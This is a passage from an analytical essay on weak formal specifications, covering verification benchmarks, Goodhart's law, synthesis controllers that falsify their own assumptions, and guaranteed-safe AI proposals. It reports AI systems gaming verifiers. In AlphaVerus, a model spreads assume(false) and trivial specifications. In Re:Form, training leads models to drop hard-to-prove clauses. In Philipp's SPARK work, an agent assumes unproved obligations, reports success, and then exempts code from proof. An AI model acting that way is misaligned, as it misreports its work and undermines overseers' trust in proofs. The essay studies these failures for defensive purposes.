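If the verifier succeeds, A(x) never has more than one member. A(x) is also never empty, because the original program meets the specification. If the verifier fails, the specification may still be strong, because the verifier may just need a hint. For example, it may have proved that two lists agree at every position but not that they are the same list.

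Failing to find a second program proves nothing either, so DafnyCert tries the equality proof first, then mutation. It saves each result as a certificate that anyone can recheck.

### Small programs in Dafny

DafnyCert works on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Silva and colleagues applied it to 3,910 verified routines from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications and 587 had strong ones. The tool settled 3,570 cases by itself. The researchers completed four of the rest by hand and gave the other 336 to an AI agent, whose certificates had to pass the same checks.

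One of the weak specifications belongs to a routine about climbing a ladder. The input is the heights of the existing rungs and the longest step the climber can take, and the output should be the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top. The only postcondition is

result ≥ 0.

For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a climber who can take steps of 1, the original program correctly returns 462, the number of rungs that must be added at heights 1 to 462. DafnyCert replaced it with a program that always returns 0, and the replacement verified against the specification, which the benchmark had labeled strong.

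In a random sample of 491 routines, mutation exposed 404 weak specifications. Replacing the routine's entire body with default outputs, as in the ladder example, was enough to expose 73% of them.

The figure of 85% does not estimate how often programmers write weak specifications, because the result depends heavily on which benchmark the routines came from:

| Benchmark | Routines | Weak | Share |
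|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 51 | 23% |
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 3,272 | 89% |

For each programming problem in VeriEquivBench, a language model wrote one specification labeled strong and one labeled weak, and only the one labeled weak had to come with code that verified. DafnyCert needs verified code, so Silva and colleagues excluded 2,612 routines without it from the two benchmarks, probably including many of the stronger specifications. The 23% for Dafny-Synthesis seems more informative, but those programs are short exercises that were also written by language models.

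The certificates contradicted the benchmarks' own labels for 638 routines, or 16.3%. Some of these contradictions arise only because VeriEquivBench labels whole files, which may contain several routines. But even in files with a single routine, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled strong were weak.

The certificates contradicted only 20 of the 218 labels that annotators gave to specifications in Dafny-Synthesis, but in 19 of those cases the annotators had called a weak specification strong, out of 51 weak ones in total. Some of these 19 labels may not be mistakes, since the annotators judged whether a specification captured the task, and a task can have several right answers. The annotators were right to object to the remaining specification, because the one output it allowed was not the one the task asked for.

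In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) describe the mutation tool that DafnyCert builds on. They used it to make 118,458 changed versions of 794 Dafny programs. Most of the programs came from a public collection, and the rest came from Amazon's encryption library and a model of Ethereum's virtual machine. On average, the specifications caught 82% of the changes that gave a clear result.

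That percentage says little about how many specifications are weak, because most surviving changes may be harmless while a single one can reveal a serious gap. The researchers therefore examined all 284 survivors in 24 randomly chosen files, counting only routines that had a postcondition:

| Result of the examination | Changed programs |
|---|---|
| Behaves exactly like the original | 157 |
| Reveals a weak specification | 77 |
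| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 came from weak specifications in five of the 24 files. One routine is supposed to add up the common divisors of two numbers, but its specification only compares the sum with each divisor separately. The common divisors of 12 and 18 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12. A program that omits 1 and 2 returns 9, and the specification accepts this because 9 is larger than any of the divisors. Three of the other specifications require everything in the output list to belong there but don't require the list to be complete, so they accept the empty list, as the earliest specification of sorting did.

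Five files out of 24 is about 21%, close to the figure for Dafny-Synthesis. But four of the five came from Dafny-Synthesis, so the match does not independently confirm that figure.

### Larger verified systems

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, tested specifications from six open-source projects written in Dafny, which are closer to software that people use. They found ten errors, at least one in each project, and the developers confirmed all ten:

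| Project | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logical formulas | 2 | A routine that builds a formula may ignore its input |
| Specification of Ethereum 2.0 | 1 | A routine may change some fields of its output arbitrarily |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | Encryption may return a zero byte for every message |
| QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on blocks | 3 | An attacker cannot copy some signatures |
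| Distributed Validator, a protocol for Ethereum | 1 | An attacker has too much freedom in creating votes |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | The server may answer every request with an error |

A simple program of about 300 lines gave the first clue to five of the errors, all in the first three projects. It warns the developer when a postcondition doesn't mention part of the input or output, but it proves nothing. In these five cases, as with IronFleet, the code itself appeared to be correct.

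IronSpec also uses mutation, but it changes the specification instead of the program. It makes the specification slightly stricter and runs the original proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the original specification allows something that the program never does, and a person has to decide whether that is intended. Because IronSpec changes the specification, it can often prove that a change does not make the specification stricter and discard that change automatically. This method revealed the errors in Distributed Validator and daisy-nfsd, though daisy-nfsd's developers already knew about theirs.

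The three errors in QBFT concern the signatures that machines running the protocol use to approve blocks. A real attacker can copy a signature from any message, but the model of the attacker allowed this only for some kinds of message. The model also let an attacker attach honest machines' signatures that it had never received, which should be impossible. The third error was a missing condition on how new blocks are made, which let even an honest machine propose a block that already carried a full set of signatures.

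The proof succeeded because these errors offset each other. Goldweber and colleagues let the attacker copy signatures freely but left the other two errors in place. The proof then failed, and they constructed a sequence of events that broke the protocol's main safety property. The original theorem was true of its model, but the model's attacker was weaker than a real one in one respect.

The errors detected in QBFT and Distributed Validator were in their environment assumptions, and none were in their main safety properties. Readers may be less likely to check those assumptions than the property in the main theorem.

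Six projects in one language are too few to give a rate, and they are not a random sample of verified software. The researchers also judged that some of the freedom IronSpec detected was intentional or harmless. Across all the specifications they tested, including small ones in which they had planted errors, 61 stricter versions survived, and 13 of these pointed to such freedom.

### Vacuous passes in hardware

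Hardware engineers met the problem earlier, when they began using model checkers on chip designs. A typical property is that every request eventually receives an acknowledgment. If a mistake prevents the design from ever making a request, the property holds and the model checker reports a pass, even if the acknowledgment logic is broken. Engineers call this a vacuous pass, a term that covers any pass in which some part of the property makes no difference to the result.

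In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Engineers had not yet corrected the problems those runs revealed, so the 20% indicates how often people make such mistakes but doesn't measure how many remain in finished chips.

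A later study at Bosch found far fewer. It checked more than 200 requirements for ten automotive components, looking for any that could never take effect because another requirement ruled out their precondition. Eight components had no such problem, one did, and the tool could not handle the last. The two results are hard to compare because the Bosch study checked requirements against each other, without a design. A requirement that passes this check could still pass vacuously on a faulty chip.

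### Specifications written by language models

Language models increasingly write specifications as well as code. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. For each problem, a model had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The model could run Verus and correct its work, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

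The researchers judged each specification by turning it into a program and running it on test cases. The program had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the tests came from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. When a hack makes a program give a wrong answer, that answer is a realistic mistake that the postcondition should reject.

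| Model | Passed every test | Passed every test it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Three open models | 21.5–25.5% | 24.8–31.8% |

The difference between the columns is the share of specifications that accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't. For GPT-5.3-Codex it was almost 19 percentage points. Such a specification can let a wrong program through if its postcondition accepts a wrong output. Suppose the task is to find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from 0. A postcondition that only requires the number at that position to be 20 accepts 1, 2 and 3, but only 1 is right. A precondition that accepts an invalid input instead makes the programmer's task harder, because the program has to handle that input too.

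The low scores of the open models are weaker evidence of this error, because many of their specifications did not compile.

The difficulty of the problems does not fully explain the failures. Among 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and every input had one right answer, the model solved 153 (82%) when asked for an ordinary Python program.

The percentages apply to contest problems, which state their inputs and outputs unusually precisely, so ordinary software may be harder to specify. The tests are also finite, so a specification that passed them all could still accept a wrong output that nobody tried. Newer models may do better.

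Asking a model to review the specifications was not a reliable substitute for running tests. GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that compiled but had failed at least one test, and it approved 49 of them.

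## What happens when a search is run against a formal specification

A weak specification does little harm if nobody searches for the programs it wrongly accepts. Suppose 1,000 programs pass a specification, 990 of them do what their users need, and the 10 wrong ones are the fastest. Someone who picks a program at random gets a wrong one 1% of the time, but someone who picks the fastest always does, even though the specification and the proofs are the same.

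Most searches fall between these two. If a search draws k programs at random and keeps the fastest, it ends with a wrong one whenever it has drawn at least one of the 10, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

| Programs drawn | Chance that the fastest is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The numbers depend on the wrong programs being fast, since choosing for speed would eliminate them if they were the slowest. Leaving out part of a task usually saves time. For example, fake_sort, which returns the empty list, is faster than any real sorting routine. Such programs also tend to be short and easy to verify, so even a search that stops at the first program to pass is more likely to return one. The danger disappears only if the specification allows a single output for each input (what DafnyCert calls a strong specification) and that output is correct.

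### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimization destroys the relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four kinds:

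- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise.
- Extremal: extreme scores lie outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship.
- Causal: an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the proxy, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

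*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind of Goodhart's law with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall people are better at the game on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. If a score is the sum of goal and noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a score of 4 consists on average of 2 points of goal and 2 of noise. A score of 6 is still better, because it contains 3 points of goal on average. This result depends on very large errors being very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether further optimization is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. Long tails, in which huge gaps are less rare, make harm more likely.

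A program can pass a finite set of tests by luck, but an exact proof against the proxy removes that source of noise because it covers every input. The remaining error is the gap between specification and requirement, the 10 wrong programs in 1,000. The regressional effect is limited to that fixed 1%, because no score is higher than "proved" and a search for a pass alone cannot optimize any further.

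The extremal effect still applies in full. People who write sorting routines do not throw away the input, so a sorted output from a human-written program almost always means a correct sort. An automated search also covers programs that no person would write, including ones that discard the input. The adversarial effect still applies too, because a proof checker's result does not depend on who wrote a program or why. The Shadow Attack on image classifiers, for example, searched for wrong labels that had large robustness certificates. A sound checker blocks the causal effect if the search can change only the program, but a search that can also change the specification, the assumptions or the environment can pass without improving the program.

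### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete goal does unlimited damage. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A machine gets a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. The machine then raises the proxy as far as it can.

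If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the proxy counts only revenue and engagement:

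| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first, which would encourage the designers to continue, and then falls below its starting value. The loss is small here because diversity and well-being cannot go below 0.

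The main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no such limit. For every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, moving too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u and every incomplete proxy, utility is sure to end at or below u once some omitted attribute can fall far enough. It fails if, for example, each unit of revenue always uses the same resources and adds the same utility as each unit of well-being, because the machine can then trade one for the other forever without changing either total.

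The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mentions concerns about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and about conditions that are "not very transparent." The paper's model is also hard to apply to formal specifications, because a program either meets a specification or doesn't, so there is nothing to increase without limit. The model fits better when an engineer asks for the *fastest* program that meets a specification. Speed is then the proxy, and the specification limits how bad the properties it mentions can get. Properties it omits, such as memory use or resistance to timing attacks, may get as bad as possible if that saves time.

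Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing any attribute outside the proxy, so that a gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard for attributes that nobody has listed. The other is to let the person regularly replace the proxy with one built from the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others, but only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The equivalent for specifications is to inspect what a search returns, add the missing clause, and search again.

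### Controllers that break their own assumptions

In reactive synthesis, a tool takes a specification and builds a controller that provably meets it. The specification usually has the form

A → G,

which means that if the environment satisfies the assumptions A, the system fulfills the guarantees G. This implication is false only when A holds and G fails. A controller can therefore satisfy it either by fulfilling G or by making A false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the owners a win as long as none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring one of them.

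Their formal example is a controller that answers requests. The environment is assumed to keep making requests forever, but never to make a new one before the controller has granted the last. The guarantee is that the controller grants every request at the next step. A controller that never grants anything meets this specification:

1. The environment makes its first request, and the controller ignores it.
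2. If the environment makes another request, it breaks the assumption about waiting for a grant.
3. If it waits, it waits forever and breaks the assumption that requests keep coming.

Either way A is false, so A → G is true. A controller that grants requests lets the environment satisfy every assumption, so the specification is not vacuous in the usual sense. The assumptions become impossible to satisfy only because of this controller's actions. This is a causal Goodhart effect that involves no noise.

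Synthesis tools do this in practice. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, asked a tool named slugs for a strategy for robot 1, which shares a maze of six cells with robot 2:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Goal of robot 1 | Passage | Goal of robot 2 |
| Lower row | Goal of robot 2, which starts here | Passage | Goal of robot 1, which starts here |

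Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so both robots have to use the passage. Robot 1 must keep visiting both of its goals, on the assumption that robot 2 does the same with its own. Without this assumption, robot 2 could park in the passage forever.

The intended strategy is for robot 1 to wait until robot 2 has gone through the passage and reached its upper goal, then go up itself, and to do the same in reverse on the way back. The strategy from slugs begins the same way, but once robot 2 has moved to the upper row, robot 1 drives to the lower left cell and stays there. Robot 2 can then never reach its lower goal again, so the assumption is false and robot 1 has met its specification without ever visiting its upper goal. If robot 2 does not move at the start, robot 1 parks in the passage instead, with the same effect.

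Majumdar and colleagues write that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) examined 79 specifications in GR(1), a restricted class for which synthesis is comparatively fast. They found that the specifications commonly let the controller force the environment to break its assumptions.

The usual method for GR(1) already blocks some of these tricks. It requires the controller to keep any guarantee about what must never happen for as long as the environment has kept its own assumptions of that kind. This rules out the controller that ignores requests, because it breaks its guarantee at the next step, before the environment has broken any assumption. But if the guarantee is only that a grant must come *eventually*, there is no definite moment when the controller breaks it, and the trick works again.

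Later methods directly rule out strategies that make the environment's assumptions impossible to satisfy. Majumdar and colleagues require that, at every point in a run, the environment can still satisfy its assumptions. No clause about what happens in each run can express this requirement, because it concerns what *could* still happen, so it needs a new algorithm. That algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the usual one and finds the intended strategy in the maze. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) likewise describes controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption, even where they could. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) instead presents an algorithm that computes assumptions the environment can satisfy whatever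 the system does, so the system cannot make them false.

These repairs work because one general rule, "do not make your own assumptions false", covers every case, and a tool can apply it without knowing anything about robots or requests. They don't strengthen guarantees that are too weak, or settle what a controller should do when the environment breaks an assumption unprompted. Bloem and colleagues imagined a tool-built air traffic system whose specification assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. The specification requires the guarantees only if that assumption holds, so when the 100th plane arrives, the system may stop serving all of them. Bloem and colleagues reviewed several methods for making controllers more cooperative or more robust, and argued that each fell short of at least one reasonable goal.

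### AI systems trained or prompted to pass a verifier

A synthesis tool searches for a controller by exact calculation. A language model also runs a search when it writes a program and revises it until a verifier accepts it, and the model often writes the specification too.

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, had a language model translate 562 programs from Dafny into Verus, the verifier for Rust. The model wrote the specification, the code and the proof, and successful translations became examples for the next round. A three-part filter removed bad ones:

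- fixed rules reject known tricks, such as the statement assume(false), which makes the verifier accept anything, since everything follows from a falsehood;
- a model compares the translation with the original program;
- an "exploit" model makes 32 attempts to satisfy the specification with something trivial, such as an empty array, and the translation is thrown out if one of them verifies.

To measure the filter's effect, the researchers ran the process without it on 100 programs. At first only one translation contained assume(false). Because it counted as a success, it became an example for the model, which was soon using the statement in all its programs. After the researchers blocked that trick, the model left small gaps in specifications or wrote trivial specifications. It also used a rare debugging option that permits infinite loops, which allows a program to pass verification without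 ever returning an answer.

With the filter, about 45% of the programs passed. The exploit model is a good test because it deliberately runs the dangerous search before anyone relies on the result. But it searches only for simple solutions, so a specification it cannot exploit may still accept a more complex wrong program.

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite task, in which a model gets a program and has to write its specification. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. When they rewarded only valid syntax and success in the Dafny verifier, the share of specifications that verified rose, but the quality of the specifications kept falling. The model had begun to leave out clauses that were hard to prove.

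Their remedy was an extra reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Write P and Q for the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ for the model's. The verifier checks that

P → P′ and P → (Q′ → Q).

The model's specification must accept every input that the reference specification accepts and guarantee at least as much about the output. For example, a reference for an absolute value function might require the result to be non-negative and equal to x or −x. The function verifies against the postcondition "the result is non-negative", but that postcondition fails this check because it does not imply that the result equals x or −x.

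The extra reward stopped the fall in quality but slightly lowered the pass rate. On 300 harder programs of a new kind, the largest model's specifications verified 14.0% of the time and matched or exceeded the reference 7.7% of the time, so counting passes alone would have overstated its success almost twofold. The references are also limited, since another language model wrote them. If a reference omits something important, a specification earns no reward for including it.

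*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote most of a collection of security software in SPARK, a version of Ada made for verification. The prover proved 49,280 individual statements, called proof obligations. One of the programs implements FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM for agreeing on keys. Its encoder packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded despite this error. Tests with published answers exposed it, but only the tests for the larger versions.

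Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. "Weak" seems more accurate than "wrong", because for FrodoKEM the agents had proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows, and nothing about what the encoder should compute. The SSH program had a similar error. The agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the session keys, and no proof obligation covered their order. The handshake still appeared to work, but the program then failed to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, which revealed the error. If both ends had run the agent's code, they would have computed the same wrong keys and exchanged data successfully.

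Those two errors look like honest misreadings of a standard. But while working on ML-KEM, an agent that could not prove some obligations told the prover to assume them and reported success. After a person noticed, a new instruction forbade this, and the agent then marked many parts of the code as exempt from proof. Exemptions could not be banned completely because some code, such as the code for network connections, needs them. Philipp concludes that an agent "will weaken the question rather than strengthen the code" if that is the easier way to pass. The skipped modules in Cryspen's library had the same result, though no AI agent was to blame.

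### How common the cheating is

The evidence does not show that AI systems usually cheat. Yan and colleagues tried their trained model on six small programs with typical Python bugs, and each time it wrote a meaningful specification instead of an empty one. Dafny verified three of the programs against their specifications and rejected the other three because their bugs made the specifications false. Philipp estimates, from a single comparison, that the agents needed 20 to 40 times less human work than verification by hand. The agents also proved the full functional correctness of several components, including the hash functions and AES encryption.

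Six programs is a very small sample, though, and the general description of the trained model implies that it had already received the extra reward for strong specifications. The result therefore suggests that a better reward works, but it is weak evidence about a model rewarded only for passing. In the experiment without a filter, a trick that appeared once in the first round was everywhere a few rounds later. So we can't safely assume that a low rate of cheating measured under one reward and one amount of search will hold under a stronger search.

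Outright tricks are the easiest problem to fix. A text search finds assume(false), and trying an empty array exposes many weak specifications. It is harder to notice that a specification omits one clause out of five, because both the specification and a program that exploits the omission look good.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians who use AI to prove conjectures face the same difficulty, because someone first has to translate the conjecture into a formal language. For example, mathematicians have long asked whether any odd number is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its divisors other than itself. If the translator leaves out "other than itself", there is a one-line proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect. The divisors of n include both n and 1, so their sum is at least n + 1. A proof checker will rightly accept this, but the proof doesn't answer the original question.

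When an AI searches many conjectures at once, such errors affect a larger share of its proofs than of the statements it was given. Suppose it attempts 1,000 hard conjectures, and translation mistakes have made 20 of them easy. If it proves those 20 and 5 of the other 980, 80% of its proofs are of the wrong statement, although only 2% of the translations were faulty. The share of wrong proofs rises as the real conjectures get harder. A surprisingly short proof of a famous conjecture is therefore a reason to reread the formal statement before the proof.

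Proof tools can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof through a command that adds the compiler to the code that must be trusted. The bug has since been fixed.

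## What these failures imply for guaranteed-safe AI

Some AI researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several such proposals under one name. Clark Barrett, one of its 17 authors, worked on Reluplex, the tool that checked the ACAS Xu networks. The paper argues that testing cannot give enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure that a more skilled attacker will find. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

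The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which checks the system, or each of its outputs, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

One proposed application of guaranteed-safe AI is a service that makes DNA to order. The safety specification requires the service to reject any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the AI system has to verify that the risk stays below a cautious limit.

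Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. The three scales are separate, so a 4 in one column is not comparable to a 4 in another:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
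| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardized tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomized tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Fuzzing from outside |
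| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI wrote and humans audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, guided by internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
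| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Engineers can hand-write a level 4 or 5 world model for some controlled settings, and have done so for aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, AI will probably have to learn or write the model, which would put it at level 2 or 3, or possibly 4.

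### Proof as the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the bolder claim that proof is the only path to AI that humans can be sure of controlling. They want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Secure chips would check the proof and block any code without one. Similar hardware would control laboratories, drones and chip factories. If terrorists tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, they would need proofs of safety for the design program, the computer chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones. AI could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker, and humans would keep control of the specification.

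Their argument that nothing else will do has three steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A powerful enough AI may find that way and, if it or its user is malicious, will exploit it.

The theorem applies to a formal description of the computer. A property proved from that description can still fail on the real machine, as WPA2's security did when an attacker made a phone reset its nonce. So the argument justifies worrying about a system without a proof, but not trusting one because it has a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro do ask for formal models of hardware and attackers, and for proofs that devices detect "every" physically possible attack. Somebody would have to describe all those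 attacks first, and in 2022 and 2024 researchers were still discovering new ways to steal secrets from ordinary processors.

They also write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That requirement is easy to formalize, but a computer that meets it can still be insecure, because Spectre reads secrets without logging in and a stolen password is a valid credential.

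### What the proof would cover

In the formula W, S ⊢ R, the world model is W. The safety specification is closer to R than to S, despite its name, because it describes acceptable outcomes in the world. The verifier therefore tries to show that

W, P ⊢ R′

where P is the AI system or its plan, and R′ is a formal version of the requirement R.

A proof of this kind, which also covers a world model, is more ambitious than most of the proofs in earlier sections. Those covered only a program and its specification, and left people to judge whether the specification was enough. For the A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw, an attempt to prove that the spoilers open promptly after every landing would have failed if the world model allowed an aircraft to touch down on one side on a wet runway. Airbus could then have seen the gap in the specification from the failed proof.

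The proviso matters because the proof does not check it. W may not match the world, R′ may not match R, and the deployed system may not match P, so at least four kinds of past failure could happen again.

The world model may leave out an actor. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification, but a verifier cannot check whether it does. The analysis of the Needham–Schroeder protocol left out dishonest users. A model of a DNA service might likewise leave out a customer who orders fragments from several companies and joins them at home, and each order would pass because the fragments are harmless on their own.

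The world model may also contain a false assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably stays safe for n steps in the model will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. However, ε is hard to know. When Airbus calculated the probability of a dive like the one on Qantas flight 72, it left out the single faulty data unit that caused that dive.

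A specification may use a measurable condition as a substitute for harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The simplest version would compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. A match is easy to detect and usually a reliable sign of danger, just as compressed struts were usually a reliable sign that a plane was on the runway. But a new sequence could have the same effect as a listed one without resembling it.

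Finally, the AI system may search for plans that exploit these gaps, as synthesis tools and language models have done with weaker specifications. This also undermines the calculation with ε. An average error rate is not enough if the system chooses its own plans, because the plans that look best may be the ones the model overestimates. The error limit has to hold for every plan the search could select.

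Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge Goodhart's law and conclude that a safety specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI system is good at planning. They also require that the specification can be completely satisfied, so that a system gains nothing by optimizing for it further. This removes one incentive to exploit gaps in the specification. But a company will usually want the cheapest or most effective plan that passes, and the search for that plan can still lead to one that is unsafe in a way the specification missed.

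### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. The position paper partly concedes this in a footnote, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics, so a model has to infer them from data.

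In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that proving a molecule is safe for people would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and they recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known purpose.

Mike Dodds works at Galois, a company that does proofs for paying clients. His *Proofs in the Wild* (2024) lists parsers, cryptography, protocols and cyber-physical systems among the subjects of that work. Even in these fields, a specification may not exist when the proof begins. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* notes that people often write one in retrospect for an existing system. The specification also has to match human intuitions and change with the requirements. If it is taken from an existing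 system, it may include that system's faults as requirements. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no earlier system to take it from.

Some of the replies are about what the proposal promises. Dickson says its advocates expect proofs that complex AI systems will have a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe answers that the safety specification can contain probabilities, so the aim is a known limit on harm. This corrects Dickson's description but does not answer the main objection, because a limit of one in a million depends on W as much as a limit of zero does.

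Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can allow for uncertainty. The second is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must itself have a good enough model, so such models are possible. That may be true, but level 3 requires a model that experts can audit, and they can't audit one inside a neural network. The third is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage. Reviewers of Ariane 5's inertial unit could not compare its limits with the new trajectory, because the specification did not include the trajectory.

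People are especially hard to model. The position paper suggests listing a set of possible behaviors for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, but a set that covers what people actually do may be too broad to prove anything useful. For the pilot told to climb 12 seconds before a collision, the proof succeeds if the set contains only delays of up to five seconds. It fails if the set contains delays of up to eight, and that failure is a useful warning. But if the set also contains pilots who descend instead, as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen, no proof can show that an instruction to climb is enough.

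*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's co-authors, answers Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and others. A commenter on it asked how anyone could make such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The examples in the position paper do not settle this. Its self-driving car example calls for models of humans and their preferences but does not provide any.

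Omohundro's reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified. Researchers did this when they added an instruction to a RISC-V processor that clears the state through which programs leak secrets. The approach is promising for chips, locks and software, but it does not help with the human body, which nobody can redesign to make verification easier.

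The position paper therefore also recommends narrow applications and a fallback. While the AI system runs, a monitor checks whether observations still agree with the world model. If they do not, a simpler backup takes over. A self-driving car cannot just switch off, so its backup would meet a smaller safety specification, such as bringing the car to a stop, under weaker assumptions.

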